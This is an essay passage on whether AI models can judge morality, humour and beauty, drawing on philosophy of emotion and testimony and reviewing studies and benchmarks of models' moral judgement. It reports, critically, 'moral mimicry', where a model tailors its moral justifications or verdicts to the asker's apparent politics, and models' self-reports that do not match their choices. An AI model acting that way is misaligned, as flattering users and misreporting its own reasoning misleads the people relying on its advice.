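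How much cultural skew matters depends on the verdict. Whether eating with one's left hand is rude depends on local custom, so a model that applies American manners in India is wrong. For moral questions, cultural skew is not enough to show that a verdict is mistaken. If moral realism is true and two cultures disagree about euthanasia, at least one is wrong, but it might be either. The skew still makes the model's verdict less trustworthy, unless there is reason to think that the community that shaped its training is more reliable than others about euthanasia.

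A model can also adapt its moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person writing the prompt. Yu and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Simmons that calls this "moral mimicry". For example, a model might defend the same policy to a conservative by appealing to loyalty and to a liberal by appealing to fairness. Simmons's work predates today's chatbots, so it can't show how often they do this. But one would expect pretraining to produce the tendency, because the first lines of a text are good evidence of what its author will write next. Raters who like to hear their own values repeated would strengthen it.

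If the model changes only its justification to suit the person asking, its verdict may still be correct, and a considerate adviser might also choose reasons that her listener will accept. But a justification chosen this way is poor evidence of why the model reached its verdict. It is worse if the verdict changes too, because whether Ted may abandon Ed doesn't depend on how the person asking votes. If the model condemns Ted when a conservative asks and excuses him when a liberal asks, its verdicts are tracking the politics of the person asking.

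## Whether a judge must be able to feel

A chatbot that condemns Ted may never have disapproved of anyone, and one that prefers the cow caption may never have found anything funny. Many people suspect that something is wrong with its verdicts for this reason, even if they are accurate. Their suspicion could mean any of these:

- *Concept:* a system that can't feel amusement doesn't know what "funny" means.
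- *Justification:* it may know what the word means, but it has no good grounds for applying it.
- *Sincerity:* it may have good grounds, but it can't really mean what it outputs.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A woman who loses her sense of humour after an illness still knows what "funny" means, though she may now be a poor judge of new jokes. A man who hears from a critic he trusts that a painting is beautiful may have good grounds for believing it, but he would be faking if he gushed about it.

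### Having the concept

A woman blind from birth knows that stop signs are red because other people told her. She can draw inferences from this, for instance that a green stop sign would confuse drivers. She may also know that red is closer to orange than to blue. If she had a device that measured light and announced the colour, she could sort socks by colour as well as anyone. It would be strange to say she has no concept of red, but she doesn't know what red looks like.

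Szigeti (2021), in *Emotions as indeterminate justifiers*, describes a theory on which it matters whether a judge can feel. For some concepts, we define the property in terms of the response to it. We can't explain what it is to be green without mentioning how green things look, but we can arguably understand how they look without having the concept of green. Sentimentalists, who explain value in terms of emotion, can say the same about funniness and amusement. Szigeti quotes Mark Johnston's view that someone who has never been moved by the particular ways in which things are beautiful, charming or banal is ignorant of those values.

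But this theory only requires that someone who understands the property also understand the response, and having the response may not be the only way to understand it. Szigeti says we can study an emotion through its triggers, the behaviour it causes, its biology, its variation between cultures, and introspection. A system without feelings could use all of these except introspection. It could learn that threats cause fear and that fear makes people retreat, and conclude that fear is a response to danger. Szigeti also describes an atheist anthropologist who learns to judge what counts as sacred in the culture she is studying, although she never feels awe.

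The comparison with colour understates one difficulty for machines. The blind woman's device works because engineers know which kinds of light make things look red. Nobody has a similar device for funniness, and the cow caption may have nothing in common with a good pun except that people laugh at both. A system that doesn't feel amusement has to classify new jokes by their similarity to old ones, and it needs people to tell it whether a new kind of joke is funny. It seems that such a system can have the concept of funniness, but only with the help of people who feel amusement.

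### The final court of appeal

Szigeti describes a "final-court-of-appeal view", on which justifying an evaluative belief ultimately requires emotional experience, and that experience can be sufficient. He compares emotional experience to seeing colours. I can believe a mailbox is red because someone told me, but somebody must have seen it. Friends can convince me that eating meat is cruel, but on this view somebody must originally have felt outrage about it.

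Even if emotion is the final test of evaluative beliefs, a judge without emotions can have justified ones, provided that somebody else has the emotions. Nobody has to be feeling them at the time. Szigeti borrows an example from David Shoemaker about two comedians who are choosing jokes for a show. They say "that's funny" or "that one isn't" without smiling. Their choices are justified because they, or their audiences, have laughed at such jokes before. A model's verdict on the cow caption could also be based on other people's laughter.

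Szigeti thinks the view is false for most values anyway. Big hairy spiders are threatening, so it is fitting to find them fearsome, but many of them aren't dangerous. To find out whether one is, we have to check something other than our fear, such as its venom. He argues similarly about blame. Philosophers dispute whether someone can be blameworthy if she couldn't have acted otherwise, or if she made only a tiny contribution to a harm that many people caused together. Studying when people feel resentment won't settle these disputes, because resentment doesn't distinguish finely enough between the cases. Szigeti compares resentment to the hearing of Japanese speakers who hear one consonant where English has both *l* and *r*.

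He still counts emotions as evidence, much as price is evidence of quality. A shopper in a hurry might sensibly take the most expensive item on the shelf, but the price alone doesn't show that the item is good.

Sentimentalists can reply that dangerous things have nothing in common except that they merit fear, so any definition of danger that leaves out fear will face counterexamples. Szigeti responds that a definition with some counterexamples may be no worse than a theory that can't specify when fear is fitting. Shoemaker instead replies that blameworthiness may be more varied than philosophers thought, so that resentment can be fitting whether or not the person could have acted otherwise. Szigeti objects that we could then learn very little from resentment about what the person did.

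Szigeti's argument is convincing about danger, because we can count injuries without relying on anyone's fear. It is less convincing about blame, because the criteria that are supposed to replace resentment are in dispute, and philosophers often test them by their own reactions to imagined cases.

If Szigeti is right, a system that can't feel resentment lacks one rough source of evidence about blame, but it can still consider who promised what and who knew about it. He concedes that humour may be an exception. Perhaps the best we can do with a joke is to consult our amusement and check that nothing is distorting it. A system without amusement would then be at a much greater disadvantage in judging jokes than a system without resentment would be in judging blame.

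### The acquaintance principle

Szigeti suspects that his argument also applies to art, where he considers admiration a rough guide to aesthetic value. Philosophers have long argued against this view. Kant wrote in 1790 that if a man doesn't find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it will not make him agree. In 1980 Richard Wollheim formulated the *acquaintance principle*, that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects". He added that one person can't pass such judgements on to another, "except within very narrow limits".

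The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) distinguishes two reasons for refusing to take someone's word about beauty. Some philosophers think that testimony can't provide aesthetic knowledge. Others think that it can, but that relying on it violates some further norm. C. Thi Nguyen thinks that the main point of engaging with art is to form judgements, and that getting them right matters less. He compares deferring to someone else to a marathon runner taking a taxi to the finish line. If this is why deferring is wrong, a user has a good reason to look at a painting herself before asking a chatbot about it, but no reason to think that the chatbot's answer is false.

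The version that threatens machines is the one about knowledge, which Sauchelli (2023), in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, defends. He separates two forms of it:

- *Object-acquaintance:* to judge an object properly, one must have experienced the object or a suitable surrogate for it.
- *Property-acquaintance:* to judge properly that something has an aesthetic property, one must have experienced that property or a suitable surrogate for it.

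A good photograph can substitute for seeing a building in person. Seeing one painting can even help someone judge another, since a person who has seen how Titian balances the figures in *Diana and Actaeon* has a reasonable idea of how he does it in *Diana and Callisto*. But the experience has to be of the right kind, so tapping on a canvas while blindfolded doesn't entitle anyone to judge how it looks.

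Louise Hanson objects that a description can be enough to judge a work of conceptual art, in which the idea matters more than the appearance. Sauchelli replies that the principle applies only to aesthetic properties. A textbook can teach me that Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* is seminal, but that is a fact about its place in art history, not an aesthetic property.

Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, raises a simpler problem. She can justifiably believe there are great poems in Chinese without having read any. Defenders of the principle might limit it to particular works, but she thinks they would have to explain why those are different. Her main example comes from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*. Miss Beevor, an untalented violin teacher, is convinced that her pupil Cordelia is gifted, until the famous teacher Hans Fechter hears Cordelia play and dismisses her cruelly. Fileva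 thinks Miss Beevor may reasonably conclude that Cordelia is no genius, just because Fechter is the better judge. On a strict reading of the principle, Miss Beevor should keep her opinion until she herself can hear what is wrong with the playing, which seems far too stubborn. Fileva thinks we should defer only to people who are better qualified to judge.

To apply the principle to machines, we have to decide what counts as experience. A model that has only read about Van Gogh's *Irises* seems to lack the required experience. But many current models also accept images, and can base a verdict on the colours and composition in a photograph of the painting. If acquaintance only requires taking in the painting's features in the right format, such a model may be acquainted with the painting. If it requires conscious experience, the model is acquainted with the painting only if it is conscious.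 Sauchelli notes that philosophers of art have said little about what acquaintance is. Most of them don't equate it with sensory perception, since a reader can be acquainted with a novel, but this leaves the model's case open.

### Being told that something is wrong or beautiful

"It's a beautiful painting, though I've never seen it" sounds odd. So does "It would be wrong for Ted to help Belinda, though I have no idea why." Both speakers seem to be relying on what philosophers call *pure testimony*, someone's word without supporting reasons.

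In *Beauty and Testimony*, Hopkins (2000) shows how hard it is to explain why we are reluctant to take other people's word about beauty. We accept their word about colours, even though judgements of colour are also based on a response, namely how the thing looks. So it isn't enough to say that judgements of beauty have to be based on pleasure, and that hearing about a painting gives no pleasure in it. Adding that the pleasure must be one's *own* only restates what we were trying to explain.

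Hopkins considers another explanation, based on Kant's view that the pleasure has to come from the right source. A listener might enjoy a symphony only because she is proud that a compatriot wrote it, and other people can't easily tell. Hopkins replies that if the listener has examined her motives carefully and says pride played no part in her enjoyment, we could take her word for that too.

Fileva suggests that part of the oddness comes from what we imply when we speak. Calling a painting beautiful generally implies that you have seen it. But nothing sounds wrong if Miss Beevor says that Fechter thinks Cordelia's playing is mediocre and that she believes him. So the belief itself may be fine, and only the way of announcing it odd.

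The moral case needs a different explanation, because we can judge Ted without having met him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers such as Alison Hills and Sarah McGrath think moral judgement requires understanding, which involves grasping the reasons. This fits the way giving reasons affects the two remarks. The remark about Ted stops sounding odd if the speaker adds that he made a promise and would gain almost nothing by breaking it, but if the other speaker adds that the painting's colours are well balanced, she still sounds as if she is quoting the catalogue.

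Philosophers disagree about whether moral or aesthetic testimony is more suspect. Wollheim thought that people could pass on moral knowledge but not aesthetic judgements, while Julia Driver, as Fileva reports, argues for almost the opposite. Allan Gibbard's expressivism leaves some room for moral testimony. He thinks that, under the right conditions, if someone else independently finds a norm credible, that gives me some reason to accept it.

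If a language model calls *Irises* beautiful because thousands of people have written that it is, it is relying more or less entirely on testimony. But nobody has told it anything about a cartoon that someone drew this morning, so it has to judge that by induction from other cartoons. Defenders of the acquaintance principle usually reject judgements of beauty based on induction, as well as those based on testimony.

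Much of a model's training text is also *impure* testimony, which includes information that supports the verdict. For example, an advice columnist may explain why a reader should have kept his promise. Fileva notes that a hearer with enough of this information can make her own judgement from the description alone. A model that learns how such reasons apply to new cases may therefore do more than repeat moral verdicts, although the reasons it learned from the columnists may be bad.

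Jokes and paintings pose a further difficulty for the model. People also learn from others what to call funny, but they can then check whether a new joke amuses them. A model that is never amused can only check its verdict against more reports, which may be poor. The encyclopedia describes Aaron Meskin's argument that people are often unreliable about art because they are snobs or lack the education to judge it. A model trained on reviews learns from these people's judgements too. Another philosopher, Wallbank, thinks the main problem is that we can't tell how reliable people are about art.

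### Meaning it

Suppose someone says that eating meat is wrong and then orders a steak without the slightest reluctance. We may doubt that she meant it. *Motivational internalism* turns this doubt into a theory:

if someone sincerely judges that it would be wrong to do something, she is motivated, at least a little, not to do it.

The motivation can be weak. A hungry vegetarian may eat meat and still sincerely believe that it is wrong. Depression is a harder case, because a severely depressed man may believe that he is wrong to neglect his friends and feel no pull to call them. Some internalists therefore claim only that a person will be motivated to the extent that she is practically rational.

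Internalism doesn't show that a judge must be able to feel unless motivation requires feeling, which is doubtful for machines. A system might reliably refuse to help with acts it classifies as wrong, and change its plans to avoid them, without feeling anything. Whether this would count as motivation depends partly on what we mean by the word, but the system's verdicts would at least affect what it does.

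Opponents of internalism appeal to the *amoralist*, who agrees that stealing is wrong, can explain why, and doesn't care at all. If such a person is possible and means what he says, then sincere moral judgement doesn't require motivation. Internalists often reply that he only means that other people *call* stealing wrong, which R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" use of the word. A model that only reproduces its community's sentiment would use "wrong" in much this way.

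The internalists' reply works less well for an amoralist who disagrees with everyone around him. Suppose he lives in a village where nobody thinks eating meat is wrong, concludes from the suffering of animals that it is, and carries on eating it. He can't mean that the villagers call it wrong. He seems to be making a moral judgement of his own and ignoring it, which suggests that strict internalism is false.

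Whether it is sincere to call a joke funny depends on what the speaker is doing. If I say "That's hilarious!" to a friend without being amused, I am misleading her. The comedians who pick jokes with straight faces are not misleading each other, because they both know they are classifying the jokes. A chatbot that feels no amusement could sincerely call the cow caption funny only as a classification, and users may well take it as an expression of amusement.

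### Taboo acts that harm nobody

Psychologists commonly separate moral verdicts from reasons by describing a taboo act that harms nobody, such as eating the flesh of someone already dead, and asking whether it is wrong. Many people insist that it is but can't give a reason, which psychologists call *moral dumbfounding*. Some take this as evidence that feelings drive moral judgement.

The preprint *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* presents such cases to OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. Their judgements were similar to people's, but they condemned the acts slightly less and were slightly less inclined to say that someone should prevent them. The models' ratings of how wrong an act was depended on their ratings of how much it "bothered" them, not on their ratings of how harmful it was. The study treats the ratings of bother as an analogue of an emotional reaction, and concludes that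 the structure of intuitive moral judgement can emerge from language alone.

This is good evidence that a system can reproduce the pattern without a human upbringing or body, but poor evidence that the models felt anything. People who write about eating pets tend to express disgust and condemnation together, and a model trained on their writing would learn to produce both ratings together.

Moral dumbfounding in people may not depend on feeling either. One rival explanation is that people condemn these acts because they could easily have caused harm, even though they didn't. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* explains dumbfounding by how people learn about taboos. When someone mentions incest, others call it wrong, perhaps show disgust, and change the subject, so people learn firmly that incest is wrong but rarely hear why. This explanation fits a language model at least as well as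 a child. The evidence about people is also narrow. *Just wrong?* points out that most published work on moral dumbfounding has used a single story, about consensual incest between a brother and sister.

The preprint's other experiment bears on whether GPT-5's moral judgements are sincere. When GPT-5 could act as an agent, it consistently condemned the taboo acts, but it often complied when someone directly asked for help with them. It always refused in a control case where the user openly stated a malicious purpose. Internalism allows other motives to outweigh a moral judgement, and engineers also train models to be helpful, so GPT-5 may not be an amoralist about taboos even though it often complies. A vegetarian might similarly drive a friend to the butcher's. The test for internalism is whether GPT-5 helps less readily with acts it condemns than with similar acts it doesn't condemn.

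Models' descriptions of their own feelings can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Crocodile Tears*, a study by Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu, gave ethical dilemmas to versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek. According to a summary by Harvard's Ash Center, the models reported feeling conflicted and then made sweeping, decisive choices. People can also agonise and then choose firmly, so this doesn't prove the reports false, but it is a reason not to rely on them.

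### Beauty and the body

*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compares how ratings of a picture's beauty relate to reported emotions and bodily sensations in people and in AI models. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which more than 500 people looked at pictures from a set of 347. They rated the beauty of each picture they saw, chose words for their emotions, and clicked on an outline of a body to show where they felt something. Abe and colleagues put similar questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were leading models in June 2025 but are now well out of date.

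The models' average beauty ratings closely followed people's average ratings but were about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher on a nine-point scale. Even so, the models' average was closer to the human average than individual people typically were, which shows how much people differ. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), a preprint from a company that sells personalised beauty advice, similarly reports that four commercial models gave faces higher ratings than 2,513 human participants did, but ranked the faces in much the same order.

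People and models also associated broadly similar emotions with beauty. Both gave more beautiful pictures higher ratings for joy and admiration and lower ones for disgust and disappointment. The exception was awe, which had no significant correlation with beauty in people but was strongly linked to it in the models in every version of the test. Abe and colleagues suggest that people may associate awe with fear, whereas the models may have picked up the link from writing about aesthetics. If so, the models reproduced what people write about beauty rather than what they feel.

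People's and models' reports of bodily sensations differed much more. People who found a picture beautiful tended to report a stronger sensation in the upper abdomen, and no other part of the body showed a significant correlation. Most of the models' results lacked this link. Instead, the models reported weaker sensations in the hands and feet for more beautiful pictures.

The study can't show that the models have no real aesthetic responses. Models have no hands or feet, so it is unclear what their reports of bodily sensation could be about. People may also write too little about sensations in their abdomens for a model to learn the pattern. Training may have discouraged honest answers, or at least natural ones. Abe and colleagues quote principles that the company Anthropic has used to train Claude, which favour the response least likely to imply that the model has a body or feelings. The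 questions also differed. People clicked on a picture of a body, while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts.

The study shows that a system can closely predict people's average ratings of a picture's beauty without reproducing the bodily sensations that accompany those ratings. Someone who holds the acquaintance principle can accept this and still deny that the models judged any picture beautiful.

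### If a system feels, and if it does not

Nobody has shown whether any AI system feels anything. Hietalahti grants that machines can already recognise punchlines and evaluate funniness, but he is unsure whether they can have a sense of humour. He names five issues to address before we credit them with a sense of humour like ours: worldview, self-consciousness, self-reflection, self-criticism and losing control.

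Hietalahti's conditions are more plausible as requirements for having a sense of humour than for tracking funniness. A model may already have something like a worldview if it represents how big mugs usually are and where milk comes from, which it needs to do to get the joke about the cow. Self-consciousness, self-reflection and self-criticism seem more relevant to laughing at oneself, and a system that can't do that could still pick winning captions. Losing control is the condition closest to a feeling. Someone who gets the giggles at a funeral can't stop, whereas a model that outputs "haha" has given no sign of losing control.

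A system that felt amusement would know what amusement is like, and could be sincere when it called a joke hilarious. But its amusement might be nothing like ours. If it found prime numbers hilarious, it could sincerely say so and still be useless to anyone choosing a caption. If funny things are those that merit amusement, we would also need some reason to think that its amusement was fitting. Moral feelings raise the same problem. Szigeti discusses a racist whose indignation at interracial marriage does not justify his belief that such marriages are wrong, because the indignation is itself unjustified. A machine that learned to feel what the people behind its training data feel could acquire that indignation too.

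If instead no system feels anything, a model could still classify captions correctly, as the anthropologist correctly classifies what is sacred. But it would need people to tell it when their sense of humour had changed. How much it would lack as a moral judge depends on who is right about emotion and blame. If Szigeti is right, it could work out much of what matters from the facts about promises, knowledge and harm. If the sentimentalists are right, its moral verdicts would ultimately rest on other people's feelings, and if they were indifferent to some cruelty, it would have no outrage of its own to correct for that.

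## Testing moral judgement

Researchers can test a model's moral verdicts without settling whether it feels anything, but they need a *reference standard*, the set of answers that a test counts as correct. No authoritative list of moral answers exists, so researchers have used the opinions of readers, the majority vote of a few annotators, or checklists written by philosophers. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT Lab, a research group that works on AI and philosophy, notes that tests use different definitions of moral competence and therefore lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

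### Advice that readers approve of

The simplest test of an AI's moral judgement is to ask people to rate its advice. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas, some of it from GPT-4o and some from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

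Scientific American quotes the preprint's claim that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published paper's title refers only to *perceived* expertise, which is more accurate because the standard is the raters' own opinion. A rater asked whether advice is morally correct can only compare it with what she already thinks or comes to think as she reads. A columnist in a slave-owning town who told his readers to free their slaves would have got terrible ratings. High ratings are evidence that advice is correct only to the extent that the raters are good judges.

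Raters also respond to how advice sounds. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) had people compare explanations by GPT-4 and by university students of why certain acts were wrong or acceptable, and people rated GPT-4's more highly. A published reply argues in its title that *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. The pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* tried to remove this influence by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. People with experience of ethical decisions then judged whose advice was more useful. This helps control for style, but useful advice can still be morally wrong, as advice on how to hide an affair might be.

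Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied whether such advice changes people's minds. In one of their dilemmas, which is much like Ted's, someone has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 for it online. The team had GPT-4o write one piece of advice for keeping the promise and another for breaking it, and did the same for five other everyday dilemmas.

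In the first experiment, 189 people read either the altruistic advice or the selfish advice and marked on a 100-point scale what the person should do. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish. It made no detectable difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD, even though people rated the philosopher as more reliable. So GPT-4o moved people towards whichever choice it argued for, whether that was keeping the promise or breaking it. The two pieces of advice can't both be right, so a model's persuasiveness doesn't show whether it is right.

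On another 100-point scale, however, people rated the quality of the altruistic advice at 79 on average and the selfish advice at 39. These ratings could mean that people recognised that the altruistic advice was correct, or simply that they preferred advice they agreed with.

The second experiment, with 490 people, introduced a chatbot called AdviceAI. It first gave some participants sensible answers to their questions and gave others absurd ones. The absurd version advised one participant with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this version very badly, yet its later advice about the dilemma influenced them about as much as the same advice from the sensible version.

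In the third experiment, AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option to its 663 participants, but it gave some of them good reasons, some no reasons, and some ridiculous ones, such as the predictions of fortune-telling squirrels. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. Together, the participants given good reasons and those given none moved about 8 points towards the selfish answer. Ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, though the team had not predicted this and treats the result with caution.

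Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice when it seems good enough. When the researchers asked, people did notice the difference in the quality of the reasons, and they rated the advice with good reasons highest. This counts against the objection that the good reasons were too obvious to add much, since anyone can think of a use for an extra $100. Approval therefore contains some information about the quality of reasons, but it does not show that a model's verdict is correct, or even that its readers have thought about whether it is.

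### Matching the majority

If researchers collect people's verdicts before showing them the model's output, that output can't bias the verdicts toward agreement with the model. The model's *label agreement* is the share of cases in which its verdict matches the reference standard.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 short cases from ETHICS, an older set of moral test questions. Each case requires a judgement about whether an act is wrong, whether an excuse or an expectation is reasonable, which of two outcomes is better, or whether someone's behaviour shows a certain character trait. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and the majority verdict became the reference standard. The five shared a broadly Central European background, and the researchers stress that the majority verdict is not moral truth.

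Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, while two annotators matched each other on about 88%. This comparison slightly overstates how well the models do relative to people, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, as with the 101 judges, and is therefore easier to match than a single person.

The models also scored below their averages on some types of question. The same three models matched the majority on only 82% to 88% of the questions about whether an expectation was reasonable. Gemma 12B, a small open model, got 50.5% on the questions about which outcome was better, about what it would get by guessing.

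When a model disagrees with the majority of annotators, it isn't always clear which is wrong. In one case, a man says he deserves a customer's recommendations because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the annotators thought this was reasonable, but all three leading models labelled it unreasonable. This counts as an error for the models. But the customer has already paid for the truck, so it is plausible that he owes the seller nothing more.

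Machidon and colleagues also looked at the reasons people and models gave. Anyone who judged an act wrong had to choose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The list goes back to Ross's duties. To compare two judges, the team divided the number of principles that both chose by the number that at least one of them chose:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

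If one judge chooses harm and promise-keeping and another chooses harm and respect, they share one of three principles, so their overlap is 0.33.

For the questions about whether an act was wrong, the average overlap in reasons was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. The team concludes from results like these that models agree with people but rely on different moral grounds. This is partly right, but a model's reasons differ from a person's only slightly more than another person's do, and the 0.35 average also includes the weaker open models.

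The leading models' agreement with each other is more unusual. Their developers probably train them on similar text and reward similar answers, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation that the reasons they give are the right ones. Someone who asks a second and third chatbot for an opinion may therefore hear much the same reasons again.

People and models differed more clearly on the questions about excuses. In one, somebody asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Overall, the annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, whereas the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

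Both reasons lead to the same verdict here, but only one would apply if the driver said he needn't pay because he had borrowed the car from a friend. That excuse would be just as irrelevant, but there would be nothing wrong with borrowing the car. A model that rejected the first excuse only because stealing is wrong would have no basis for rejecting the second.

In these questions, people chose promise-keeping more often than any other principle. The models also cited it much less than people did, and cited harm and respect more. This would be a problem in Ted's case, where breaking the promise harms Ed slightly less than keeping it would harm Belinda. A model that condemned Ted because of the harm to Ed would give the common-sense answer for a reason that supports the opposite answer.

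A principle that a model picks from a list may have played no part in producing its verdict. Machidon and colleagues therefore treat the choices as stated grounds that people can inspect and dispute, not as evidence of what happens inside the model.

### Checklists by philosophers

Choosing principles from a list is a crude way to give reasons. In *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), models instead write their own analysis of each dilemma. Philosophers wrote a checklist for each of the 1,000 dilemmas, setting out what a good analysis should include. In the public half of the set, each dilemma has between 10 and 30 criteria, weighted by importance. One criterion might be that the answer lists everyone affected. Another language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

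Strong models score only about 60% to 75% on this test. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores don't show that the models reason badly, because a good open answer may leave out many relevant considerations in order to develop a clear line of argument. The philosophers wrote checklists rather than open answers. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task and used MoReBench's automated judge to measure how much of each philosopher's checklist the model's checklist covered.

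On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the models got these scores against the philosophers' criteria:

| Model | Score of its checklist | Score of its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first three rows support Zhu and Lazar. A model that leaves a consideration out of its answer can often produce it when asked for a list. Zhu and Lazar also point out that nobody has scored philosophers' open answers in the same way, so we don't know whether 70% is better or worse than a philosopher would score.

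The last four rows pose a problem for Zhu and Lazar. Llama 3.2 3B has only about three billion weights, but its checklists covered 81% of the philosophers' criteria. Two of the other small models did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify most of what matters. I'm more inclined to doubt the measure, but both explanations fit the scores.

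A checklist of general points, such as considering everyone affected and admitting uncertainty, will match part of what a philosopher wrote about almost any dilemma. One could check for this by comparing a model's checklist for one dilemma with the philosopher's checklist for another. If the model's checklist still covered 60% of the philosopher's, much of the 81% would have little to do with the specific dilemma.

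The open answers separate the models better, with the small models scoring between 53% and 59%, well below the leading ones. Open answers are also closer to how people use chatbots. Someone who asks whether to sell his laptop to his uncle wants advice rather than a marking scheme, and he doesn't benefit from a model's ability to list the uncle's reliance on the promise if its advice leaves that out.

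Zhu and Lazar also found that, on 100 dilemmas, 11 models' checklists contained 5,748 criteria missing from the philosophers' checklists, while the philosophers' contained 2,542 missing from the models'. But about 59% of the models' extra criteria concerned either practical wisdom and framing, such as giving steps the person can act on, or humility about what one knows. The two sides were almost level on consequences, harms and benefits. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' additions may not count as moral considerations.

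Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too demanding. Some required an answer to do two things at once, or to make a point in a particular way, although under MoReBench's instructions, criteria should be ones that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite criteria that were too specific, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the results. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

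This would be more convincing if people had done the rewriting, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the models scored. A criterion may also be specific because a particular fact matters in the case. The rewritten test distinguishes poorly between models. Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. Zhu and Lazar show that the original scores are weak evidence of bad moral reasoning, but the new scores are also weak evidence of good reasoning. They acknowledge that checklists can't test whether an argument is valid or whether its recommendation follows from it.

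Even a perfect checklist test would measure agreement with the philosophers who wrote the checklists. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early system, MedEthEx, that learned from a medical ethicist's rulings on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its trainer would say. MoReBench can include considerations from several moral outlooks, but somebody has to decide which considerations earn points and how many.

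### Finding what matters in a messy story

In most moral tests, the people who wrote the cases have already done part of the model's work. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the ways this happens. Writers leave out background details, use words like "steal" and "lie" that make the moral issue obvious, and end with a question about what the person should do. One published case even begins by stating that a policeman faces a moral dilemma, whereas in real life people first have to notice the dilemma themselves.

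In the first of two experiments by Kilov and colleagues, six models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 published cases. For each case, they identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what further information they would want. The researchers picked the best human response to each case. Then 590 raters compared responses in pairs, without being told which came from models, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

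The team converted the choices into scores with the same formula that preference training uses. GPT-4o scored 0.33 above the human responses at identifying relevant features, which means raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. Three other models also did significantly better than people on this task, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

For the second experiment, the researchers chose 12 cases from an unpublished collection so that no model could have seen them in training. They removed morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than members of the public at identifying which features of a case mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and raters would prefer its answer to a person's only about 41% of the time. The other three models did about as well as people. None of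 the six differed significantly from people at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

Kilov and colleagues think that ordinary tests overestimate models because the tests don't require them to work out which details matter. Their results fit this, but the two experiments differed in more than the presence of irrelevant details. The cases in the second experiment were new and unpublished, while memorised discussions of the older cases may have helped the models in the first. Most raters lived in North America in the first experiment and in the United Kingdom in the second. A cleaner test would use the same new cases with and without the irrelevant details.

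Kilov and colleagues admit that raters may also have been responding to style. But style alone doesn't easily explain the reversal, because the same models presumably wrote in much the same way both times.

The reference standard is still approval, although the questions are narrower than in Dillion's study. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026, conference version) reports that an average of 72% of raters sided with the majority on each comparison in the first experiment. This is weaker agreement than it sounds, because raters who tossed coins would produce a figure of a little over 60%, since one side usually comes out ahead by chance.

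The second experiment also included professional moral philosophers, and raters didn't score their answers significantly above the public's on any task. Perhaps philosophers are no better than other people at these tasks, or perhaps they are better and the raters couldn't tell. In the second case, raters might also miss superior moral reasoning in a model.

All six models are now well out of date, so the experiments are weak evidence of how today's models would do. But they are a good reason not to trust a high score on tidy, published cases.

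### Changing the circumstances

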